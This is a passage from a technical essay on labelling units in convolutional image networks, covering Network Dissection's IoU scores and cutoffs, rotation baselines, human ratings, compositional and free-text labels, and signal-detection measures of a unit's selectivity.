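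A low IoU can also come from blurred outlines. The activation maps are coarse, so the region around a small lamp usually extends past its edges. If the region is twice as wide and twice as high as the lamp, the IoU is 0.25, even if the unit responds to every lamp and nothing else. Blurring alone is unlikely to lower the score to 0.04, because the region would have to cover 25 times the lamp's area. A unit with that score probably also responds to other things or misses most lamps, and the score does not show which.

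A unit's best label can describe only part of what the unit responds to. For one unit in a later layer of GoogLeNet, the best label is "airplane", with an IoU of 0.144, more than three times the cutoff. Bau and colleagues note that the unit activates on white ellipsoids as well as jets, so "airplane" is the closest available label for a visual property that has no label of its own in Broden.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on scenes. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts shared a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18, but a similar type of object in only 13. One detector for white dogs became a waterfall detector. The further training changed the weights, so the unit may really have stopped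 responding to dogs, but it would have needed to change much less if it had responded to white, shaggy surfaces all along.

### Comparing units with random mixtures

The chance level of 0.003 applies to one concept chosen in advance. Network Dissection scores each unit against 1,197 concepts and keeps the highest score, which will be above a typical one even if the unit has no semantic meaning. To judge the results, we need to know how many labels the same procedure would assign to arbitrary directions in the layer.

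Before 2017, there was reason to expect that arbitrary directions (weighted sums of units) would match labelled concepts as often as single units do. Szegedy and colleagues had found that images that strongly activate random directions were as coherent as those that strongly activate single units. If this were true in general, learning that unit 13 detects lamps would tell us little about that unit, because almost any weighted sum of units would detect something.

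Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. At each position of the image, the fifth layer of their scene-trained AlexNet produces 256 numbers, one per unit, which we can write as a vector $f(x)$. They multiply it by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$:

$$r = Q f(x), \qquad g(f(x)) = g(Q^{\top} r)$$

Each of the 256 new values is a weighted sum of all the old units. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose $Q^{\top}$ undoes it exactly, so the rotated layer contains the same information as before. If $g$ is the rest of the network, applying $Q^{\top}$ to the rotated layer before $g$ gives exactly the same class scores.

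They then ran Network Dissection on the mixtures, treating each one as a unit, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. When they rotated the layer only part of the way, the number fell by less, and larger rotations reduced it more.

The comparison used the same 1,197 concepts and 0.5% threshold for the mixtures as for the units, so it accounts for chance matches. It suggests that most names in the original layer are not due to chance. But the mixtures still had about a fifth as many unique names as the units, so a direction can score above 0.04 without being a natural part of the network.

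Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The count dropped in both, and by more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with. They also tested whether a network can be trained on the output of a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, reset the remaining layers to random weights, and retrained them. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original layer as input and to 51.7% with the rotated one. A network can therefore perform equally well with far fewer units that match a concept, so good accuracy does not show that its units are meaningful.

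Zhou and colleagues show the best single unit next to the best mixture for five concepts. For most of them, the unit has both the higher IoU and the more coherent top images. For "head", the mixture's top images look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than the unit's. Someone who saw only the pictures would have little reason to prefer the unit. Szegedy and colleagues may have reached their conclusion this way. The "head" example also fits the finding in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often look interpretable.

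The experiment compares a whole layer with random alternatives, so it does not test whether unit 13 in particular is a good lamp detector. It also does not show that units are the best directions to examine. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, search for a rotation that makes a layer's directions easier to interpret, and report that this works for several networks. A random rotation would almost never produce such directions.

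Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest that training favours single units because of the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero in each unit separately. They prove that the next layer can compensate exactly for an invertible matrix applied before a ReLU only if that matrix does no more than reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors. A general rotation mixes the units before the negative values are removed, and no later matrix can undo the effect. A ReLU therefore makes individual units special, while a layer without one gives training no such reason to favour them.

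Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In a normal ResNet-50, which has a ReLU at the point they examined, the share of units with an accepted name fell with rotation, as in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, the share stayed about level. In ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function there, the share rose. Before rotation, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer units with an accepted name than the normal ResNet-50.

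The 2017 result thus seems to hold for layers that end in a ReLU, such as AlexNet's, but not for convolutional networks in general. In the ConvNeXt layer, random mixtures of units scored slightly better on this measure than individual units did.

### Asking people about the names

IoU measures how well a name fits the labelled pixels, but not whether the name describes the unit well, so Bau and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw a word or short phrase and 15 images for a unit of the scene-trained AlexNet, with the regions of strongest activation marked. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the marked patches.

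The phrases came either from Network Dissection or from people who had named the same units for the 2014 study. Three people had described each unit, and if these people disagreed, the authors used the description given with the most confidence. Workers first checked these human descriptions, and a unit counted as interpretable only if they found its description valid. For the interpretable units, the authors mixed human and automatic phrases in random order and did not tell the workers where each phrase came from.

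| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase rated descriptive | Automatic phrase rated descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues describe the automatic names in the fifth layer as comparable to human ones. That is generous given a gap of 20 percentage points, although 71% is respectable for a program that chooses from a fixed list. Most automatic names in the first layer failed, which they explain by noting that Broden's colours and textures can match a good interpretation for only a minority of the units there.

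In the fifth layer, the automatic names did best on scenes, where workers accepted 86% of them and 81% of the human names. There are only 21 scene units, so the difference is one unit. For objects, workers accepted 75% of the automatic names and 90% of the human names. The gap was widest for textures, at 39% and 96%. Part of the disagreement comes from different but reasonable descriptions of the same patches. In the fourth layer, for example, the program labelled one unit "chequered" that people had called "windows", and labelled another "crosswalk" that people had called "horizontal lines".

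The percentages exclude units for which people had found no valid description. If we count every unit, workers endorsed automatic names for about 138 of 256 units (54%) in the fifth layer and about 21 of 96 (22%) in the first. The selection also favours the human phrases in the comparison. A unit entered the study only if one group of workers had already approved its human phrase, so a second group could be expected to approve most of these phrases too, as it did. Nobody had screened the automatic phrases in this way, so the true gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

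People checked the quantitative method by looking at top images, even though the method was meant to improve on that practice. Training did not assign a concept to any unit in AlexNet, so there was no independent record to compare the names against, and human judgement was the best standard available.

But the workers saw only top images, so their votes measure how well a name fits those images. IoU also accounts for misses and weaker responses to other things, and the study cannot show whether it does so well. Bau and colleagues report the ratings by layer, and Zhou and colleagues by type of concept, but neither paper reports them by IoU, so we cannot tell whether workers accepted names with an IoU of 0.05 less often than names with an IoU of 0.2. That comparison would have been a useful test of the cutoff.

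### Units with a known concept

Training units on known concepts establishes the correct concept for each unit in advance. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) did this with PSPNet, a network that assigns every pixel of a street photograph to a class. They added a layer of 70 units and trained each unit on one material or part, such as wood, hair or a lampshade. They could then check whether a score recovers the right concept from the activation maps.

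IoU gave the wrong name for all four units in the comparison. The best match for the lampshade unit was "painted", followed by "brown". The hair and foot units both matched "torso" best, and the wood unit matched "brown". All four top matches had an IoU of 0.07, above the 0.04 threshold.

Losch and colleagues blame the way IoU treats small areas. If an annotation covers only two pixels and the unit hits one of them and one pixel beside them, the IoU is already down to 1/3. They propose to average two scores, the IoU for the concept and the IoU for everything outside it:

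$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|} + \frac{\sum|\overline{M}\cap \overline{L}|}{\sum|\overline{M}\cup \overline{L}|}\right)$$

The bars over $M$ and $L$ stand for the pixels outside the highlighted region and outside the concept. With this score, the top concept was "shade" for the lampshade unit and "wood" for the wood unit. "Hair" came second to "person" for the hair unit, and "foot" tied with "person" for the foot unit. The margins are small, with "wood" scoring 0.53 and "floor" 0.52. For a small concept, the second term is close to 1 almost regardless of what the unit does, so scores a little above 0.5 do not mean much by themselves.

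Losch and colleagues give only four examples, which they chose to illustrate a fault. The examples also test IoU as a score, separately from the fixed activation threshold. Still, they show that a wrong name can pass the cutoff. The study with workers could not show this because it had no correct name to compare with.

The activation threshold can also cause Network Dissection to miss units. Some of the layers that Losch and colleagues trained have units that output only 0 or 1. The method may set the threshold for such a unit at 1, and if activations must exceed the threshold, no region is highlighted. With its default settings, Network Dissection named only 4 of 25 units in one of these layers. Losch and colleagues named 20 by searching for the threshold that gave the best score for each pair of unit and concept. The additional names may not all be correct, but a method that misses units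 merely because of how their values are distributed cannot compare different kinds of network fairly.

Other scores can give different labels from IoU on ordinary networks too. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) confirms that the best IoU scores of units in a ResNet18 trained on scenes are far above random ones. But for one example unit, the best label is "car" by IoU and "ocean" by a score based on how well the unit's activation separates images with the concept from images without it.

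### Whether the ranking depends on the cutoff

Bau and colleagues argue that the choice of 0.04 as the cutoff hardly matters, because a different cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. They rank the networks by unique detectors as ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet; Zhou and colleagues place DenseNet second. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the method to chest X-rays, also uses 0.04 and says that only the comparison between models is of interest.

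Neither of the two papers on Network Dissection reports the counts for any other cutoff, so readers cannot check the claim from the papers. It would fail if one network had many units with mediocre scores and another had fewer units with better ones. The project page shows 30 hand-picked units, ten from each of three networks, and all of them pass at 0.04. At a cutoff of 0.10, all ten GoogLeNet units pass, along with eight from ResNet and four from VGG. At 0.15, ResNet leads with six, GoogLeNet has two and VGG has one. The order of ResNet and GoogLeNet therefore depends on the cutoff in this sample, although a hand-picked sample is not enough to refute a claim about whole layers.

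The order certainly depends on what one counts. Zhou, Bau and Torralba give both totals for object detectors in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Training images | Object detectors | Unique object detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Places is the collection of scene photographs. Training AlexNet on Places instead of ImageNet gives more object detectors, both in total and counting only unique ones. Training ResNet on Places gives more unique detectors but fewer in total, because many units in the ImageNet network share a name, most often "dog".

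The size of the layer matters even more. The ResNet layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's, and so eight times as many chances to match a new concept. Dividing the number of unique object detectors by the number of units reverses the order of the two scene-trained networks, with AlexNet at 16% and ResNet at 4%. Zhou and colleagues report that VGG comes first when they divide the number of unique detectors of all types by the number of units. They prefer the undivided count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers, but they list its possible bias towards large networks among the weaknesses of their method.

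Losch and colleagues object that any single cutoff gives a "false sense of security", since a network could have a perfect result with every unit at barely more than 0.04. They avoid the choice by counting the units that pass at every cutoff $\xi$ from 0.5 to 1 and taking the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{AUiC} = \frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{mIoU}_k \ge \xi\right]d\xi$$

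Here $K$ is the number of units, $\mathrm{mIoU}_k$ is the score of unit $k$ with its best concept, and the bracket contributes 1 for each unit that passes. A unit that scores 0.6 passes for a fifth of the cutoff range and one that scores 0.9 passes for four fifths, so better matches count for more. Many fair detectors and a few excellent ones can still give the same total. Plotting the curve would show the difference, and plotting it for AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet would show whether their order changes with the cutoff.

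## How the choice of concepts and probe images changes the label

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from Broden's list. Even if a label scores above the cutoff, a description outside the list might fit the unit better, or a different concept might score highest on other photographs.

### Missing and correlated concepts

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. The unit then stays unnamed, so counting named units underestimates how many have a meaning. The problem is worse if a labelled concept often appears with the missing one, because the unit may then get the wrong name with a respectable score.

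This is probably what happened to the unit in AlexNet's fourth layer that people called "horizontal lines" and the program labeled "crosswalk". Broden's texture labels apply to whole photographs from a separate texture collection, so annotators did not outline the lines in its street scenes, but they did outline the crosswalks, which consist of parallel stripes.

An invented example shows how well such a substitute can score. Suppose a unit fires on horizontal lines of every kind and highlights 0.5% of all pixels. Crosswalks cover 0.3% of all pixels, and a fifth of the highlighted area (0.1% of all pixels) lies on them. The IoU with "crosswalk" is then

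$$\frac{0.1}{0.5+0.3-0.1}\approx 0.14,$$

which is more than three times the cutoff and better than about half of the showcase units on the Network Dissection project page. Yet 80% of the highlighted area lies on window blinds, stairs and shelves. "Crosswalk" wins all the same if every other concept on the list does worse. To choose between the two names, one would need photographs in which they come apart, such as blinds, or crosswalks whose stripes run up the image instead of across it.

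### Logical combinations of concepts

One remedy is to build new concepts out of the labelled ones. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let a label combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they use a beam search, which follows up only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the unit's highlighted regions, and keep the ten best.
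2. Join each of these ten to every other concept in turn, and score the resulting formulas.
3. Keep the ten best formulas, and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 concepts from Broden. When each label was a single concept, as in Network Dissection, the mean IoU was 0.059. Allowing up to ten concepts per label raised it by 68%, to 0.099.

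For some units the longer label is clearly better. The best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. It includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, badminton and volleyball courts, but excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest labelled concept. Another unit has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Cradles, buses and fire escapes have little in common except vertical rails, which Broden does not label.

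Mu and Andreas sorted 128 random units by inspecting their formulas by hand, which again depends on visual judgement. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose concepts are related in meaning, like the sports fields, and 28 had formulas whose concepts are related only visually, like the rails. The other ten respond to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

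### When a longer formula stops explaining

The rise in IoU is weaker evidence than it looks. A search over formulas of up to ten concepts includes all the single concepts, so the best score cannot fall as the limit rises, and each added concept may overlap with the highlighted area by chance. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. In their ResNet18 experiment, the mean IoU rose from 0.05 for single concepts to 0.08 for formulas of three. But the average share of the highlighted area that lay on the label rose only from 14% to 15%, so most of what the units highlighted remained unexplained.

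Mu and Andreas also report that labels become more distinctive when they combine concepts. Only 42% of the single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, and 15 units shared the label "pool table". With formulas of three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are specialised. However, 1,105 concepts and three connectives allow about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, so even two units that behave almost identically would rarely get the same formula.

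A formula's length is a poor guide to whether it explains anything. The ten concepts for unit 106 amount to one idea, which we can use to predict responses to things not on the list, such as a basketball court. We can't predict anything new from "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" until someone interprets it as "vertical rails", which we can then test with drawings of rails. Without such an interpretation, the formula only records what the unit matched in one dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a label on images that weren't used to choose it, which would show how much of the gain from a longer formula was overfitting.

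An odd formula can still describe how the network behaves. The formula for one unit that contributes to the class "clean room" included ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks trained on the same scenes did not make this mistake, so the association seems specific to the ResNet-18 they analysed.

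Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards combinations that score poorly at first. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search guaranteed to find the highest IoU among formulas of up to three concepts. It returned a different formula from beam search for 9% of the units in a ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. Among the units with differing formulas, mean IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161, but in most of these cases the two formulas contained different concepts. A reader who sees only the winning formula therefore can't tell that a rather different one scored almost as well.

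Some formulas include conditions that the dataset cannot test. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no examples of this. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes only flowers in dining rooms. The dataset does contain examples of those.

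### Labels for the whole range of activations

All the labels so far describe the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues suspect this leaves out much of what a unit does, because they found in preliminary experiments that the network also uses weaker activations in its decisions. They sort all of a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters of similar values and use each cluster's lowest and highest values as the limits of a range. Each range gets its own highlighted regions and its own formula of up to three concepts.

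In the last layer of a ResNet18, the labels for the weakest activations had the highest scores and the least meaning:

| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Share with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default label is a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", which recurs for many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and got labels of this kind in every range, so the search returns them even when activations are random. Their high IoU can arise by chance. About 54% of the area highlighted in the weakest range lies on its label, and a union of colours that covers half of all pixels would overlap about as much with a random area. An IoU of 0.27 would be excellent for the strongest activations but is no evidence of meaning for the weakest. Scores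 from different ranges therefore can't be compared without a baseline for each range.

In the higher ranges, the method adds information. One unit responds to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings as the activation grows. Another is labelled with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, which a label based only on the strongest activations would not show. When La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 units by hand, only about 15% had related labels in all five ranges. They count the other 85% as polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found by looking at the strongest activations. Some of the difference comes from the stricter requirement that all five labels be related, and La Rosa and colleagues describe the judgement as subjective.

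### Concept hierarchies

A dataset may have labels for cats and tigers but none for felines, and a unit that responds to felines will then get one of the narrower names or none. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, fill this gap with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and records, for example, that a cat is a feline and a feline is a carnivore. They form the outline of a broader concept by merging the outlines of everything below it. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ with the label $c$, then

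$$L_{\text{feline}}(x) = L_{\text{cat}}(x) \cup L_{\text{tiger}}(x) \cup \dots$$

This raised the number of object concepts in Broden from 672 to 1,177 without new annotation. In AlexNet, the added concepts made up more than half of those that passed the cutoff, even when it was low.

A broader concept can have a lower IoU than a narrower one. For one unit in ResNet-18, "house" had an IoU of 0.098 and "building" only 0.031, since most of the area that "building" adds does not excite the unit. The ranking also depends on the measure. Massidda and Bacciu also rank concepts by the share of their area that the unit highlights, which is concept coverage counted in pixels. By this measure, the best label for the same unit was "bandstand" (0.631), followed by "pavilion" and "shed", and "house" was not in the top five. They prefer this measure for polysemantic units, because a unit can have high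 coverage for several concepts at once. But it favours narrow concepts, as any measure of coverage alone does.

A hierarchy of meanings only offers concepts that group things by kind, so it would never put cradles, buses and fire escapes together. Visual groupings like this one may be common. In Zhou and colleagues' retraining experiment, a unit's old and new concepts more often shared a shape or texture than a type of object.

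### Labels in free text

Instead of extending the list, some methods generate a description in ordinary language. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, which learns from human descriptions. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the top images of about 20,000 units from seven networks, with the highlighted regions marked, and wrote down what the regions had in common. Three workers described each unit. A captioning model trained on these descriptions then estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give the description $d$ for the set $E$ of a unit's 15 top images. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability of the same description for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidates with the captioning model and picks the one with the highest value of

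$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d).$$

The second term favours specific descriptions. In an invented example, "animals" has a probability of 0.30 for these images and 0.10 for units in general, while "floppy ears" has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −0.74 for "animals" and −0.23 for "floppy ears", so MILAN picks "floppy ears" even though the captioning model gives it a lower probability for these images.

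On four networks that MILAN had not seen in training, its descriptions were closer to human descriptions than those of earlier methods, as measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas between 0.01 and 0.03. The paper attributes the formulas' low scores partly to their smaller vocabulary. The form of the labels probably matters too, since "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" does not resemble a sentence written by a person, even if it picks out the right regions.

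Free-text labels have errors of their own. MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes, gave vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns", and omitted cupcakes from its description of a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. It is also trained on the images that activate units most strongly and evaluated against descriptions of such images, which don't show when a unit fails to respond. This matters for the paper's first example, a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without animals.

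CLIP-Dissect avoids the human descriptions by using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, summarise how this and other methods choose a label:

| Method | Form of the label | Score that selects it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | one listed concept | IoU | outlined concepts |
| Mu and Andreas | formula | IoU | outlined concepts |
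| INVERT | formula | AUC, the separation of images with and without the concept | concept labels for whole images |
| MILAN | free text | probability for these images, adjusted for how common the text is | captioning model |
| CLIP-Dissect | free text | a softer version of MILAN's score | CLIP |

INVERT is the method from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. CLIP-Dissect can use any set of words, because CLIP matches the words to images and nobody has to outline concepts by hand. Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses existing language models to word its labels. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), it generates a detailed description from the most activating images without a specially trained model. In the original evaluations of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, people judged whether the labels fit highly activating images. Oikarinen and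 colleagues class this test as close to measuring only agreement with the top images, so it would not reveal a label that is too broad.

Two preprints from April 2026 continue this line of work. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) examines whether vision-language models write better labels for units of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 when they also receive contrastive examples. *LINE* (2026) uses a large language model to develop a label over several rounds. Both reduce each activation map to a single number per image, which makes it possible to label components that have no map but discards the location of the response. For example, if a unit fires on the grass in photographs of cows, the number doesn't show whether it responded to the grass or the cow.

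### Testing text labels on generated images

No dataset has outlines for "grass near animals", so one cannot compute an IoU for such a label. Kopf and colleagues test it by creating the images. Their procedure, CoSy, gives the label to a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, and records the unit's average activation over each image it produces. It then compares these values $b_1,\dots,b_m$ with the values $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for ordinary control photographs:

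$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}[a_i<b_j], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\mathrm{sd}(a)}$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image does, so 0.5 is chance level. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the unit's average activations on the generated and control images, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

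Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on output units of networks trained on ImageNet, since each of these units corresponds to a known class. For ResNet18, the correct class names had a mean AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random class names had 0.47 and −0.11. Generated images activated the output units slightly more than real photographs of the same class. Kopf and colleagues also found that existing labelling methods differed widely in quality, and that labels were generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones.

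These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct name from a random one. Distinguishing it from a name that is almost correct is a harder and more common problem, and both scores have a bias there that Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. ImageNet classes are also easier to draw than many descriptions of hidden units. An image generator trained on photographs will probably often put a bedside table under a lamp, so a unit for bedside tables could be mistaken for a lamp unit here too.

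### Changing the probe images

A unit's label also depends on which photographs researchers show the network. La Rosa and colleagues, who credit Ramaswamy and colleagues with this observation, acknowledge that it applies to their own method. Their general findings about activation ranges held on other datasets, but they don't claim that a particular unit would keep its label.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) examined 2,048 units of a ResNet50 that had learned to tell bird species apart. There were no suitable outlines for the bird photographs, so for comparison the study first used ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. Some labels for the strongest activations then contained "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, or "car", with 0.22. The score of 0.328 is higher than that of any showcase unit on the Network Dissection project page.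 La Rosa and Gilpin call such labels hallucinations. The overlap is real, and a unit may well fire on pool tables when the scenes contain no birds. But pool tables are absent from the network's task, and the score does not show what the unit detects in a photograph of a bird.

A segmentation model can draw the outlines of the concepts. The user writes a list of words, and the model, CAT-Seg, assigns each pixel to the word that fits best, so any collection of photographs can serve as the probe dataset. With bird photographs and a list that included species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU for the strongest activations was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the scenes. When 100 participants rated the labels from 1 to 5 for relevance to the task, the mean rating rose from 1.51 to 4.30.

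The same study included labels from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary of everyday objects. These labels were often just "bird" or "animal", and participants rated their relevance at only 2.59. But participants rated them above the specific labels, at 3.83 against 3.32, when asked how many of the named concepts appeared in the highlighted regions. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to give a label like "bird" a low rating. This is another reason not to rely on asking people whether a name fits.

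Labels can change with the outlines used to mark each concept, even if the photographs and the list of words stay the same. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 512 units of a scene-trained ResNet18 twice, once with ADE20K's human outlines and once with outlines from the segmentation model CAT-Seg. The mean IoU for the strongest activations was similar, 0.070 and 0.079, but the two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts. Agreement was higher for weaker activations, up to 91%, though many of those labels are defaults. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" in one set and "video player" in the other. Others are mistakes by CAT-Seg, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. For 19% of the concepts, the two versions rarely or never appeared together in the images that matched the label. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute such cases to visual patterns for which neither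 version had a word.

Adding a missing word is easy when a model draws the outlines. One unit's label contained "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, with an IoU of 0.093. From the highlighted regions, La Rosa and Gilpin suspected that the unit responded to shops and shop windows, for which ADE20K has no labels. They added the words and had CAT-Seg draw new outlines, and the search selected the new concepts, which had a higher IoU. Provided that CAT-Seg can recognise a shop window, this tested the idea they had formed by inspection, because the search would have ignored the new words if they had fitted worse than the old ones. But La Rosa and Gilpin got the idea from the same photographs on which they measured the improvement, so the new label still needs a test on other photographs.

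## Counting misses and false alarms

When La Rosa and Gilpin added words for shops and shop windows to their list, the unit's IoU rose. The new score still doesn't tell us how often the unit fires where there is no shop, or how often it fails to fire where there is one, because IoU combines both errors in a single number. Signal detection theory keeps them apart. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator can miss an aircraft or raise the alarm over nothing, and psychologists use it to study perception. For a unit, it sorts the images into four groups:

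| | Image shows the concept | Image does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | hit | false alarm |
| Unit does not fire | miss | correct rejection |

The hit rate is another name for concept coverage. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without the concept that activate the unit. Subtracting one from the other gives the informedness:

$$J = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct rejections}}$$

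Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often with and without the concept. Top-image agreement is hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms, measured at a very strict threshold. All these numbers change with the threshold.

### A unit for Monarch butterflies

Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity on the same units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, including signal-detection measures, top-image agreement, Network Dissection and human judgements of synthesized images. They used only the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look a little more selective than they are.

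One of their examples is fc6.1199, unit 1199 in the layer that follows the convolutional ones. Units in this layer produce one number per image instead of an activation map, so they have no highlighted region to inspect, but we can count their hits and misses in the same way. The top-image agreement of fc6.1199 for Monarch butterflies is 0.98, far above the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required. But at the threshold that gives this agreement, the unit's activation is high enough for only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch images, so its concept coverage is 0.048.

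Most of the difference between the agreement of 0.98 and the coverage of 0.048 comes from the threshold. An agreement of 0.98 with 59 hits means that about 60 images exceeded the threshold. Since there are 1,241 Monarchs, even a perfect Monarch detector would have a coverage of only 0.048 if 60 images exceeded its threshold. But the agreement score contains no information about the other 1,182 Monarchs. To learn how the unit responds to them, we have to lower the threshold and see which other images exceed it.

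At a lower threshold, the unit has an informedness of 0.91, which it would reach if, for example, it fired on 95% of the Monarchs and 4% of the other images. This would be very good performance in a perception experiment.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If the unit fires on 95% of them and on 4% of the 720,295 other photographs, it has 1,179 hits and 28,812 false alarms. About 96% of the images that activate the unit therefore do not show a Monarch.

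This is a base-rate effect, and it would occur with any detector for something rare. If half the images in the collection showed Monarchs, and the unit had the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, 96% of the images that activate it would show Monarchs. In the original collection, hits would outnumber false alarms only if the unit fired on fewer than about one in 600 of the other images. Most classes in this set are even rarer than Monarchs, with an average of about 720 photographs each.

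Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images that activate the unit are false alarms, which doesn't fit an informedness of 0.91. Since the hit rate can't exceed 1, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.09. That allows at most 64,827 false alarms, or 98% of the activating images if the unit responds to every Monarch. With the same hit rate, a share above 99% would need a false-alarm rate of about 17%, and the informedness would then be at most 0.83. The reported share may come from a looser threshold, or it may be an error.

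The difference between 96% and 99% hardly affects their argument. It matters more that an informedness of 0.91 is compatible with very different shares of false alarms:

| Monarchs that activate the unit | Other images that activate it | Hits | False alarms | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 1,241 | 64,827 | 98% |
| 95% | 4% | 1,179 | 28,812 | 96% |
| 92% | 1% | 1,142 | 7,203 | 86% |
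| 91.1% | 0.1% | 1,131 | 720 | 39% |

The units in the first and last rows have the same informedness, but most people would call only the one in the last row a Monarch detector. Anyone who reports informedness for a rare concept should therefore also give the number of false alarms.

Some of the false alarms may be near misses, such as photographs of other butterflies. But these could account for no more than 6,500 of the 28,812 false alarms in the second row, because ImageNet has only five other butterfly classes, with at most 1,300 photographs each. Changing the name to "butterfly" would therefore still leave most of the false alarms.

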